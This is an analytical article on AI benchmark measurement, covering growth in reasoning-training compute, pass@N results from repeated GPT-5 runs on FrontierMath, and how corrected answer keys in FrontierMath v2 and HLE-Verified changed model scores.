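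GPT-5 was part of a wider slowdown in the growth of training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate it would have grown more than fiftyfold in the two and a half years after GPT-4. But most leading models from that period, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and didn't clearly beat the best models from other companies.

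### How fast reasoning training grew

Total training compute grew slowly, but the compute used for reasoning training grew very fast. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimated how much further it could grow. The best clue about OpenAI's models was a chart from the o3 presentation, which indicated that o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier.

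OpenAI's presenters didn't explain what kind of compute the chart referred to. Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly compute for reasoning training alone. The chart included an early version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scored about 25% on the AIME. A model with so little compute in total, including pre-training, would have been nearly useless on that exam.

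For absolute amounts, Epoch AI had to use models from more open developers:

| Model | Compute for the reinforcement learning stage | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million | about 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | about 10²³ FLOP | under 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | under 10²⁰ FLOP | under 0.01% |

The estimate for Phi-4-reasoning shows how such figures are calculated. Microsoft trained the model for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and eight attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, the total is about 460 million tokens. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. The model has 14 billion parameters, so training took 6 × 14 billion × 460 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

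Llama-Nemotron Ultra and Phi-4-reasoning are poor guides to how much reinforcement learning o1 or o3 needed, because they first learned from solutions written by other reasoning models and so needed less of it. R1 is a better guide because it scored about the same as o1, though o1 was probably larger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million on reinforcement learning was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise the amount to hundreds of millions and billions.

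The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times R1's reinforcement learning. That is a gap of 2.2 powers of ten. Growing tenfold every four months, reasoning training would gain 0.25 powers of ten a month, while the largest runs, growing fourfold a year, would gain 0.05. The gap would then close in

2.2 / (0.25 − 0.05) = 11 months.

If compute for reasoning training grew tenfold every three months, it would catch up with the largest training runs in about 8 months. If it grew tenfold every five months, it would take about 15. That puts the catch-up around the first half of 2026, after which compute for reasoning training could grow only as fast as total compute. Epoch AI therefore expected its growth to slow to about fourfold a year within a year or so, and thought that progress in reasoning models might slow too. A shortage of suitable problems could stop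 the growth earlier. But if better data and algorithms had caused most of the progress so far, progress could continue at the same pace.

Two months later, xAI claimed that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had reached the scale of pre-training. If this is accurate, one developer had run out of room for easy growth sooner than the calculation suggests. In September 2025, Epoch AI repeated that such growth couldn't last much more than another year, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since attributed GPT-6 Astra to advances in both pre-training and reasoning, which is consistent with that forecast, but it gave no compute figures.

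Progress on FrontierMath didn't slow in the meantime. The best result on Tiers 1–3 doubled in seven months, from GPT-5's 25% to GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%, partly because of a larger token budget. Refuting the forecast about compute would take figures that the leading developers rarely disclose, but if growth in reasoning-training compute did slow, something else made up for it.

### When a method works better at scale

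The question of how much of the rise came from the new method and how much from scale may have no single answer, for the same reason as with training and answer length. Suppose a test gives these scores:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pre-trained model | 2% | 8% |
| Larger pre-trained model | 6% | 24% |

The score rises by 22 points from the smaller model without reasoning training to the larger model with it. Reasoning training accounts for 6 of those points (27%) if it is added before the move to the larger model, and 18 (82%) if it is added after.

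In this example, the order doesn't matter if gains are measured as factors. Reasoning training multiplies the score by four and the larger model multiplies it by three, whichever comes first. But if the larger model scored 36% after reasoning training, the training would have multiplied the smaller model's score by four and the larger one's by six, and the order would matter again. Something similar happened with DeepSeek's V4 models on HLE, where going from Non-think to High multiplied the smaller model's score by 3.6 and the larger one's by 4.5.

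The best experiments on methods that depend on scale concern pre-training. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated which inventions had made pre-training more efficient. Ho and others (2024) had estimated the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at a factor of 22,000. Gundlach's team started with a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, such as the way it encodes the positions of words, and measured how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements they studied gave a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains, so methods can also reduce each other's benefits.

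The missing efficiency came from methods whose benefit grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C), such that the new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old one achieves with compute C. Suppose a model's prediction error, above the minimum that no model can avoid, falls as a·C^(−α) with the old method and as b·C^(−β) with the new one. Then

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β).

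If α and β are equal, the gain is the same at every scale. If β is 25% larger than α, the exponent of C is 0.2, so 100 times as much compute makes the gain 2.5 times as large.

They tested this by training Transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of language model before the Transformer, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower error, which takes more compute with either design. Extrapolating the trend to the compute levels of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. By contrast, the changes made to Transformers since 2017 gave about the same benefit at every size tested.

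Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, measured in powers of ten, to the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and to a better balance between model size and amount of text. Most of this gain would not show up in small models, so an estimate of the Transformer's advantage based on large models does not apply to small ones. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, however, so the figures for real systems depend on a very long extrapolation. The experiments also measured how well models predict text, and reasoning training may behave differently.

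Reasoning training may work better on larger models. tmychow argues that reinforcement learning works better on models with more pre-training, and the V4 scores are consistent with this. The three releases of 2025 can't test it, because each shows only one combination of model size and reasoning training. GPT-4.5 is a large model without reasoning training, and GPT-5 is probably a smaller one with it. A test would also need scores for GPT-5's base model without reasoning training and for GPT-4.5 with it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had neither the time nor the spare compute to build a reasoning version of GPT-4.5. Even all four scores would be hard to interpret if OpenAI had also changed the training text, the network design and the other stages of training between the two models, as developers usually do between generations.

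## GPT-5 run 32 times, reliability against newly solved problems

GPT-5 scored 25% on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath in August 2025. It could have reached that average by solving the same quarter of the problems every time, or by solving each problem on one attempt in four. Later models' higher scores could likewise come from greater reliability on problems that earlier models sometimes solved, or from solving problems that no earlier model had solved. Epoch AI would call a gain that came entirely from previously solved problems improved reliability, and one that included many newly solved problems a meaningful advance in capability. In October 2025, its researcher Greg Burnham ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems 32 times to see how many it could solve with more attempts.

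### Counting problems solved at least once

The measure he used, pass@N, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. The simplest way to measure pass@8 is to run the model eight times and count, but the result depends heavily on luck. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard remedy. The tester makes a larger number of attempts, n, counts the correct ones for each problem, c, and computes

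pass@N = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)].

The fraction is the chance that N attempts, drawn at random from the n, are all failures. Suppose a model solves a problem in 4 of 32 runs. For N = 8, the fraction is C(28, 8) / C(32, 8), or about 0.30, so the problem counts as 70% solved. Using the observed success rate of 12.5% in 1 − (1 − p)^N gives 66%. That estimate is too low on average because it amounts to drawing with replacement, so the same failed run can be drawn several times.

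*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the formula assumes independent attempts and an n that is fairly large relative to N. When N equals n, the formula just counts the problems solved at least once. That count is still a fair estimate, but another 32 runs would give a slightly different number.

FrontierMath suits pass@32 because its answers are hard to guess. A model guessing at random on a multiple-choice question with five options has a more than 99.9% chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts, so pass@32 would be almost meaningless for the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

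A model with a better single-run score can have a lower pass@N. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with three problems. Model A solves them with probabilities of 0.1%, 70% and 90%, and model B with 5%, 10% and 25%. On one attempt, A averages 53% and B 13%. With 20 attempts per problem, A reaches 67%, because it almost never solves its hardest problem, while B reaches 84%.

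### The 32 runs

Burnham meant to use GPT-5's high reasoning effort, but a bug in Epoch AI's software set it to medium. He doubted that this changed the conclusions. With the usual token budget, high scored 27% and medium scored 25%. All 32 runs used Epoch AI's standard scaffold with ten times the usual token budget.

| Attempts per problem (N) | pass@N | Gain from doubling N | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
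| 1 | 29% | – | 85 |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points | 101 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points | 114 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points | 123 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points | 130 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points | 134 |

Each doubling of GPT-5's attempts added about one point less than the one before. Studies of other benchmarks had found that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so every doubling adds the same amount. If GPT-5 had kept gaining 5.4 points per doubling, it would have reached 56% after 32 attempts and 100% after about 9,000. If the gains kept shrinking at the observed rate, it would gain another half point at 64 attempts and then nothing. Burnham assumed the gains would last somewhat longer and put the limit below 50%, though he couldn't rule out very slow growth that never stops.

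GPT-5 was fairly reliable on the problems it could solve. It solved 85 problems in a typical run and 134 at least once, so its average success rate on those 134 was about 63%. Perfect reliability on them would have raised its score by 17 points, to 46%. A higher score would have required solving problems it had failed in all 32 runs.

Burnham then randomly chose ten of the 125 problems, out of 290, that neither GPT-5 nor any other model had solved, and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. It solved none. If more than about 30 of the 125 had been easy to solve with 100 extra attempts, the sample would very probably have included one. The result is therefore strong evidence that GPT-5 could not solve many more problems with a moderate number of extra attempts. As Burnham noted, it is weaker evidence about problems that GPT-5 has only a very small chance of solving.

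### What the token budget changed

GPT-5's score on a single run rose from 25% to 29% when Burnham raised its token budget from 100,000 to 1,000,000. It ran out of tokens on 3% of the problems, about nine, with the smaller budget and on none with the larger one. Solving all nine would have added only three points, less than the four-point rise.

Chance could account for the rest. The table itself gives an estimate of how much a single score varies. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, a second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by

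[1 − (1 − p)²] − p = p(1 − p),

which is also the variance of a single attempt. The average over all problems is 5.4%, so the number solved in one run has a variance of about 0.054 × 290, or 15.7. Its standard deviation is about four problems, or 1.4 points, and two runs under identical settings typically differ by about two. The four-point gain is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

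The smaller budget may also have lowered GPT-5's score on problems where it never reached the limit. If the old prompt, like the later one, forced the model to submit an answer once it had used 66% of its budget, GPT-5 had to stop at 66,000 tokens and may have submitted some answers too early.

Epoch AI adopted the larger budget for all models in November 2025, just before it tested Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points above GPT-5's original score, and giving GPT-5 the same budget cuts that lead by about four points. The budget was a minor cause of the rise at that stage, but it could matter more for models that write longer answers.

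### Steady improvement and sudden jumps

A problem can go from almost never solved to usually solved without any sudden change in the model. As a rough approximation, Burnham treats a problem as k steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. If one wrong step ruins the answer, the chance of a correct solution is p^k. The table below shows p^k for ten steps.

| Reliability of each step | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 attempts |
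|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 11% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 35% | nearly 100% |
| 0.95 | 60% | nearly 100% |

A seemingly modest increase in the chance of getting each step right, from 0.8 to 0.95, raises the score on ten-step problems from 11% to 60%. Someone who sees only the final scores could easily conclude that the model had acquired a new ability, partly because all-or-nothing grading gives no credit for correct steps in a failed attempt.

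The table also shows why reliability and new capability are hard to tell apart. With a 0.5 chance of success at each step, all 32 attempts would probably fail, and the problem would be recorded as unsolved. At 0.8, it would almost certainly be solved. The same gradual improvement that makes a model more reliable on familiar problems can therefore produce a newly solved one. Burnham would count even the 0.5 case as within reach, although the model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of success. His extra attempts at ten problems could not have settled such cases, because even if all ten had been of this kind, the 1,000 attempts would still have had a 38% chance of producing no solutions.

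A model can catch a mistake and go back, which makes real solutions more reliable than the formula predicts. But one step may need an idea that the model rarely produces. If the model gets nine steps right 99% of the time and the tenth 1% of the time, it solves the problem in about 0.9% of attempts, and perfecting the nine easy steps would raise that only to 1%.

### The pooled 57% and the limit of 70%

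GPT-5 is only one model, so Burnham also combined its 32 runs with 95 others that Epoch AI had collected from various models and scaffolds. These included 52 ordinary benchmark runs, 20 runs of o4-mini, and 16 of ChatGPT agent. The 127 runs solved 165 problems, or 57%, at least once.

He sorted the runs into six groups, mostly by model, and found that 140 of the 165 problems were solved in at least two groups. Models from 2025 could evidently solve mostly the same problems, even when they came from different developers. The main exception was ChatGPT agent, which had web search.

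To estimate how far the pool could grow if Epoch AI kept running the same models, Burnham did the following:

1. He started with the 57% already solved.
2. He extrapolated the shrinking gains of GPT-5 and ChatGPT agent. ChatGPT agent had gone from 27% on one attempt to 49% on sixteen, and its last doubling had added four points, so he expected another three, two and one. With GPT-5's small remainder, this came to seven points and a total of 64%.
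3. For all the other models, he had no comparable curve. He assumed that they would add as much as ChatGPT agent, another six points, which brought the total to 70%.

He also assumed that none of these additions would overlap, although most problems solved by one group had also been solved by another. This makes the limit generous, but other assumptions could make it too low. Many of the models in the pool had only a few runs, and with more, one of them might have solved quite different problems. The estimate also extrapolates from only four or five doublings, so it could miss a long tail of rare successes.

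The 30% above the limit includes some problems that were too hard and some that were faulty. Burnham allowed for faults in 10% of the set, more than the 7% Epoch AI had estimated at launch, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were too hard. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems across all tiers, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. On those figures, faulty problems could account for most of the 30%, since a correct solution to a problem with a wrong answer key would have been marked wrong every time.

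### Training on problems that a model sometimes solves

Burnham expected that more training could make occasional successes dependable, and the way developers train reasoning models gives some reason to agree. Reinforcement learning rewards correct attempts, so a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 1.6%.

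*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models caught up with the trained models on mathematics problems after tens or hundreds of attempts, then passed them, much as model B passed model A. This is what one would expect if training mainly improves reliability.

Pass@N counts any correct final answer, even if the reasoning behind it is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that the base models' success may therefore reflect a weakness of the measure, and that training does improve reasoning. FrontierMath has the same weakness, though accidental success is much rarer there than on easier tests.

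To test whether training has extended what a model can do, the 2026 paper proposes giving the model the same large number of attempts before and after training and checking whether it now solves problems it never solved before. It argues that a curriculum, which usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, can pass this test because successes on easier problems give the model something to build on. Standard reinforcement learning may thus improve reliability but do little to help models solve new problems, though this needn't be true of every method. Successive OpenAI models may also differ in pre-training, so results on small research models can't determine whether OpenAI's models became more reliable on FrontierMath or became able to solve new problems.

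### What later models solved

In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that the best score on Tiers 1–3 would reach 70% in the first half of 2026. Burnham found this plausible because models had already solved 57% of the problems at least once. OpenAI reported 40.3% for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50% in March. That is about 145 problems, fewer than the 165 that models had solved at least once by October. The whole gain over GPT-5 could therefore have come from better reliability, but Epoch AI hasn't published how many of the 145 no model had solved before.

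For Tier 4, it has published enough to give a partial answer. The counts below are out of the 48 private problems of v1.

| Date | Best single run in Epoch AI's post | Solved at least once by any model |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro, 6 (13%) | 9 (19%) |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 15 (31%) | 17 (35%) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, 18 (38%) | 20 (42%) |

Epoch AI reported in January that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. New problems contributed even more to the gain from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. The January 2026 re-grading credited GPT-5 Pro with one extra problem, which raised its score to seven and the number of problems that any model had solved by October to at most ten. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, so at least eight of them were problems that no model had solved by October. The problems already solved by October can account for at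 most three of its 11-problem gain over GPT-5 Pro.

Better reliability alone therefore can't explain the rise on Tier 4, at least if any previously unsolved problem counts as new. But Epoch AI had run far fewer strong models on Tier 4 than on Tiers 1–3. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row, so earlier models may already have been able to solve some of the new problems.

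Repeated attempts by a later model support this more cautious reading. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4 at its highest reasoning effort, and the model solved 38% of the problems at least once. GPT-5.4 Pro got the same score in a single run. In one of the ten runs, GPT-5.4 solved a problem by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki that no earlier model had solved. With fewer runs, Epoch AI might have recorded that problem as beyond the model's ability.

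The mathematicians who wrote the problems had mixed views of the solutions. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved Joel Hass's problem, he suggested a harder version, which the model also solved. Ken Ono generally approved of the solution to his problem but found the explanation somewhat lacking in rigor. Jay Pantone judged the solutions to two of his problems valid, but they used numerical shortcuts that he hadn't intended. With such shortcuts, a model can solve a problem without having learned the mathematics that the problem was meant to test.

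Another author thought models kept failing his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. When he met the problem in his own research, he had to attempt the proof, and the truth turned out to be more subtle. This suggests why more attempts sometimes don't help. If a model makes the same wrong assumption every time, every attempt fails and pass@N stops growing, even though a single change of approach might be enough.

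By summer, much higher scores had appeared, but on v2 of the test, which Epoch AI released in June. Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, a page of results for the model, lists 22% on the corrected Tier 4 and 55% on what is very probably the corrected Tiers 1–3. That 55% is about 157 of 285 problems, which is more than the 134 that GPT-5 solved at least once in 32 runs on v1, and above the 50% limit Burnham had estimated for any number of attempts. The two results may come from different reasoning efforts, but on v1 the high setting scored only two points more than the medium one, so most of the increase must come from the corrected problems and answer keys. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives 67% for that model, apparently on the same problems, compared with the 40.3% OpenAI reported on v1.

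This leaves Burnham's estimate partly refuted and partly untested. The observed totals describe results on v1 with its faulty answer keys, but they were clearly too low as estimates of what the models of 2025 could do, at least for GPT-5. The 70% limit never applied to later models, so GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 doesn't contradict it. Comparing that score with the 42% of March can't show how much of the gain came from better reliability and how much from newly solved problems, because some of the 28 problems unsolved in March had wrong answers on file, and a model may have solved them correctly months earlier.

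Epoch AI could still separate these effects for Tiers 1–3. It could regrade the stored answers from the 127 old runs where only the answer key was wrong, and run the old models on the new problem statement where the statement changed. It could then compare the corrected pool with the problems that later models solved to count how many were newly solved. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a list of its publications up to September 2026, includes the October experiment but no such follow-up.

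## The corrected answer keys of 2026

GPT-5's score on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath nearly doubled in 2026 without any change to the model, because Epoch AI corrected the test. On 11 May, Epoch AI announced that its AI-assisted review had flagged about a third of the problems, and it held back new scores until people had checked the flags. By the time it released v2 on 12 June, the share of problems found to have errors had risen to 42%.

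| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in v1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in v2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A missing condition or a wrong sign is a small mistake, but under all-or-nothing grading it can make the whole problem useless as a test.

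Earlier estimates, such as the 7% from the launch and Burnham's 10%, were far lower than 42%. When Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time, about 1 in 20 problems needed correction, which it compared to the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known image collection. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, applies this comparison to the 42%, but Epoch AI made it about the 1 in 20 figure.

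Chance in the choice of subsample can't explain the difference. If 42% of the problems were faulty and the second reviewers caught every error, even a sample of 20 would have contained at most one faulty problem only about 3 times in 10,000. The reviewers must have missed most of the errors or counted only some kinds. They may have missed errors because following a colleague's written solution is easier than spending hours solving the problem independently.

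### Why low scores hid the errors

While models failed nearly every problem, wrong answer keys made almost no difference to their scores. About 147 of the 350 problems were faulty. A model able to solve 2% of problems would have answered about three of these correctly, and the grader would have marked those three wrong along with more than 340 others, so nobody had much reason to look at them. A model able to solve 80% would have had about 118 correct answers marked wrong.

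Strong models also make errors in the answer key easier to find. If two models from different developers submit the same large number and the key has a different one, the key is worth rechecking. If each model independently solves a share s of the problems, the expected number of faulty problems that both answer correctly is 147 × s². That is 0.06 at 2%, 37 at 50% and 94 at 80%. Real models tend to solve the same problems, which raises the number at low scores, but it still increases steeply as scores rise.

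The two Tier 4 faults of January 2026 fit this account. On one problem, Epoch AI found that its grader had rejected correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2. The other problem's statement was faulty, and after Epoch AI fixed it, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the problem. No earlier model had answered the first problem correctly, so none could have exposed the grader's fault that way.

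Secrecy probably delayed the discovery too, since outsiders couldn't read the private problems and report mistakes. But publishing a problem doesn't guarantee that readers will find its mistakes quickly. The misprinted sample problem was in a public set dated 28 February 2025, and Epoch AI corrected it on 23 January 2026.

### The ceiling on a score

Let s be the share of problems that a model can really solve, ρ the share with faulty keys, and m the chance that the model's answer happens to match a faulty key. If the faulty problems are about as hard as the others, then

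observed score = s × (1 − ρ) + m × ρ.

When answers are intricate, m is usually close to zero, though a model can match a wrong key by making the same mistake as the author. The highest possible score is then about 1 − ρ, or 57% for Tiers 1–3 of v1 and 62% for Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 in March 2026 was therefore close to the maximum.

Below the ceiling, every real gain appears smaller than it is. On Tiers 1–3, a model that improves from 80% to 95% goes from 46% to 54% on the faulty test. Anyone who expects scores to continue toward 100% will see progress flatten out just as models are finishing the sound problems. Replacing the keys then adds

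ρ × (s − m)

to the score. This is less than one point for a model that solves 2% of the problems and 34 points for one that solves 80%. The correction therefore makes the newest models appear to jump, while hardly changing the scores of 2024.

The formula can be checked against results for models tested on both versions. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, gives GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on v2. Digital Applied gives v1 and v2 scores for GPT-5.5 and Google's AI co-mathematician, taking the v2 scores from LM Council, an unofficial leaderboard. GPT-5's v1 score is the average of Burnham's 32 runs, and OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's v1 score. The last column shows the v1 score that the formula predicts if m is zero, which is the v2 score multiplied by the share of sound problems in v1.

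| Model | Tier | v1 | v2 | Difference in points | Predicted v1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1–3 | 29% | 55% | 26 | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1–3 | 40% | 67% | 27 | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 50% | 82% | 32 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 38% | 59% | 21 | 36% |
| AI co-mathematician | 4 | 48% | 76% | 28 | 47% |
| GPT-5.5, very high effort | 4 | 35% | 72.5% | 37 | 45% |

Five of the six predictions are within three points of the actual score, surprisingly close given that the settings sometimes differed between versions. This many errors in the answer keys are enough to explain the rise.

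GPT-5.5 is the exception, because the correction can't account for all of its near-doubling, which Digital Applied treats as the clearest illustration of the correction. The model solved 17 of 48 private problems on v1 and about 30 of 41 on v2. Epoch AI had changed only 12 of those 41, so if GPT-5.5 had solved the same 17 problems again and all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached 29, or 71%. The second run probably went better or used different settings. Digital Applied cautions that the figures were reported at different times and have wide error margins.

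GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on v1 and v2 help explain the jump in record scores between March and June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4 of v2, according to Epoch AI's newsletter. Those scores are 37 and 50 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's on v1. On Tiers 1–3, the correction accounts for 32 of the 37 points and the stronger model for about five. On Tier 4, the correction accounts for 21 points and the stronger model for 29, though either number could be off by several points because the tier has only 41 problems.

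The ceiling also changes the meaning of the October 2025 pool, in which 127 runs had together solved 57% of Tiers 1–3, almost exactly the share of problems that were sound. If the runs rarely matched the answer key on faulty problems, the models of 2025 had together solved nearly every sound problem. With so many runs, some likely did match, especially where Epoch AI later clarified a problem's statement but kept its answer, so a few sound problems probably remained unsolved.

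Human results on v1 need the same adjustment. Digital Applied mentions a competition at MIT in which teams of exceptional undergraduates and experts averaged 19% on 23 problems from Tiers 1–3 and collectively solved 35%. If 43% of those problems were faulty too, the adjusted figures would be about 33% and 61%. Fable 5 would still be well ahead, but by less than comparing 87% with 19% suggests.

Epoch AI says that models rank similarly on v1 and v2, so v1 comparisons between models tested at the same time are still fairly reliable, though on Tier 4 GPT-5.4 Pro was slightly ahead of GPT-5.5 on v1 and is 14 points behind on v2. The longer history of scores is harder to correct. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reproduces Epoch AI's posts, indicates that Epoch AI re-ran only a selection of notable models at first. Where a model has only a v1 score, dividing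 it by 0.57 or 0.62 gives a rough estimate of its v2 score.

### Error rates in Humanity's Last Exam

The organizers of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) also underestimated how many errors would get through. Their reviewers checked whether a question followed the guidelines and weren't expected to verify the whole solution. The filter had increased the share of errors, because questions with wrong keys were more likely to pass it. About 19% of attempts passed, so if 4% of all attempts had wrong keys and nearly all of those passed, more than a fifth of the surviving questions would have been faulty.

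*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports two audits before the release, each on a sample of 200 questions. Students from leading American universities fully solved the questions, and the organizers relayed each suspected error between the question's author and the auditors until they agreed. After the first audit, the organizers removed or revised questions with common faults, such as answers that depended on rounding. The process gave an estimated expert disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public set. With 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval would be about 10% to 20%.

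FutureHouse, a research organization that applies AI to biology and chemistry, gave a higher figure for those subjects in a July 2025 announcement by Andrew White, *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*. The organizers then had several experts review a subset of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found disagreement on about 18%. The rate rose to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as wrong. They argued that this stricter standard explained most of the difference from FutureHouse's figure, because a single reviewer may not know the source that confirms an answer. They added that some critics had looked for a source proving an answer when the question asked only for the most plausible option.

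The arithmetic supports part of this reply. Suppose 82% of the questions are sound and each of three reviewers independently objects to 3% of the sound ones by mistake. At least one reviewer would then object to 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%, of the sound questions. That would raise the estimated error rate by about seven points, from 18% to 25%.

But a lone dissenter may be the only reviewer who knows the paper that refutes the answer. The organizers also give question authors, who had earned co-authorship and sometimes prize money for their questions, a chance to reply. Requiring reviewers to agree therefore tends to miss errors, while relying on a single reviewer produces false alarms. The true rate for this subset is probably between 18% and FutureHouse's 30%.

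### HLE-Verified

A team at the Chinese company Alibaba went through all 2,500 questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, describe two stages:

1. Outside specialists judged the problem, the answer and the written solution of each question separately. Several AI models attempted the question eight times each, and software compared their answers with the key. The team's own experts then decided, and accepted a question only if they had positive grounds to think both problem and answer were right. This left 668 questions that needed no change.
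2. Two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the faulty questions, under the rule that a repair must not change what the question was meant to test. Models contributed further proposals. The team's experts chose or combined the repairs and certified 1,143 revised questions.

The remaining 689 questions are uncertain. The experts disagreed about them, or lacked the knowledge or sources to decide, so the team published them with a note on the expertise each one needs.

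Many of the 1,143 revised questions had a flaw only in the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these counts don't mean that only 27% of HLE is correct. For a more informative measure, Zhai and colleagues ran each model five times on the original and revised versions of the text-only questions and averaged the scores. The last two columns below cover only questions whose statement or answer had changed.

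| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
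| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarize the gains as 7 to 10 points overall and 30 to 40 points on the faulty questions. Dividing the overall gain by the gain on faulty questions gives the share of the test they changed. The result is about 26% for GPT-5.2 (9.95 / 38.04) and similar for the other models, so the team altered the statement or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only questions.

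Some of those changes didn't affect the grading, because the models had already got the questions right. Dividing a model's overall gain by its accuracy on the changed questions gives a rough rate for the errors that did affect it. This rate is 19% for GPT-5.2 and between 16% and 24% for all seven models. That is not far above the organizers' 15.4%, but it excludes any errors among the 689 uncertain questions.

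At the organizers' error rate, the ceiling for HLE is about 85%, and at a 19% error rate it is about 81%. Multiple-choice questions raise the ceiling slightly, because a model can pick the wrong option that the key marks as correct. The best score on Scale AI's leaderboard in November 2026, 54.8%, would correspond to 65% or 68% on a test with a correct key. HLE's errors lowered the scores of early 2025 models very little. At a 19% error rate, o1's 8.0% would have been just under 10% with a correct key, so the errors made the rise from o1 to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

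Errors in the original test also made models look more overconfident, because a model that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident when the key is wrong. After the revision, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 on the whole test and from 63 to 28 on the changed questions. Repairing faulty question statements raised the models' stated confidence by about 2 to 11 points, which suggests that the models had partly detected that something was missing.

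### Models as auditors

Epoch AI and the HLE-Verified team both used strong models to look for errors in the tests, then used the corrected tests to measure strong models. If the auditors adopt a model's wrong answer as the new key, models will score higher without having solved anything. Scores will be biased even if every correction is right. A search guided by disagreement between models and the key finds wrong keys that lower models' scores but misses wrong keys that models happen to match, so nearly all the corrections will raise scores.

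Models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an error in the answer key than it looks. One FrontierMath contributor thought models kept failing his problem because they made the same plausible assumption. If he was right, an audit based on model votes could have flagged his correct answer as an error.

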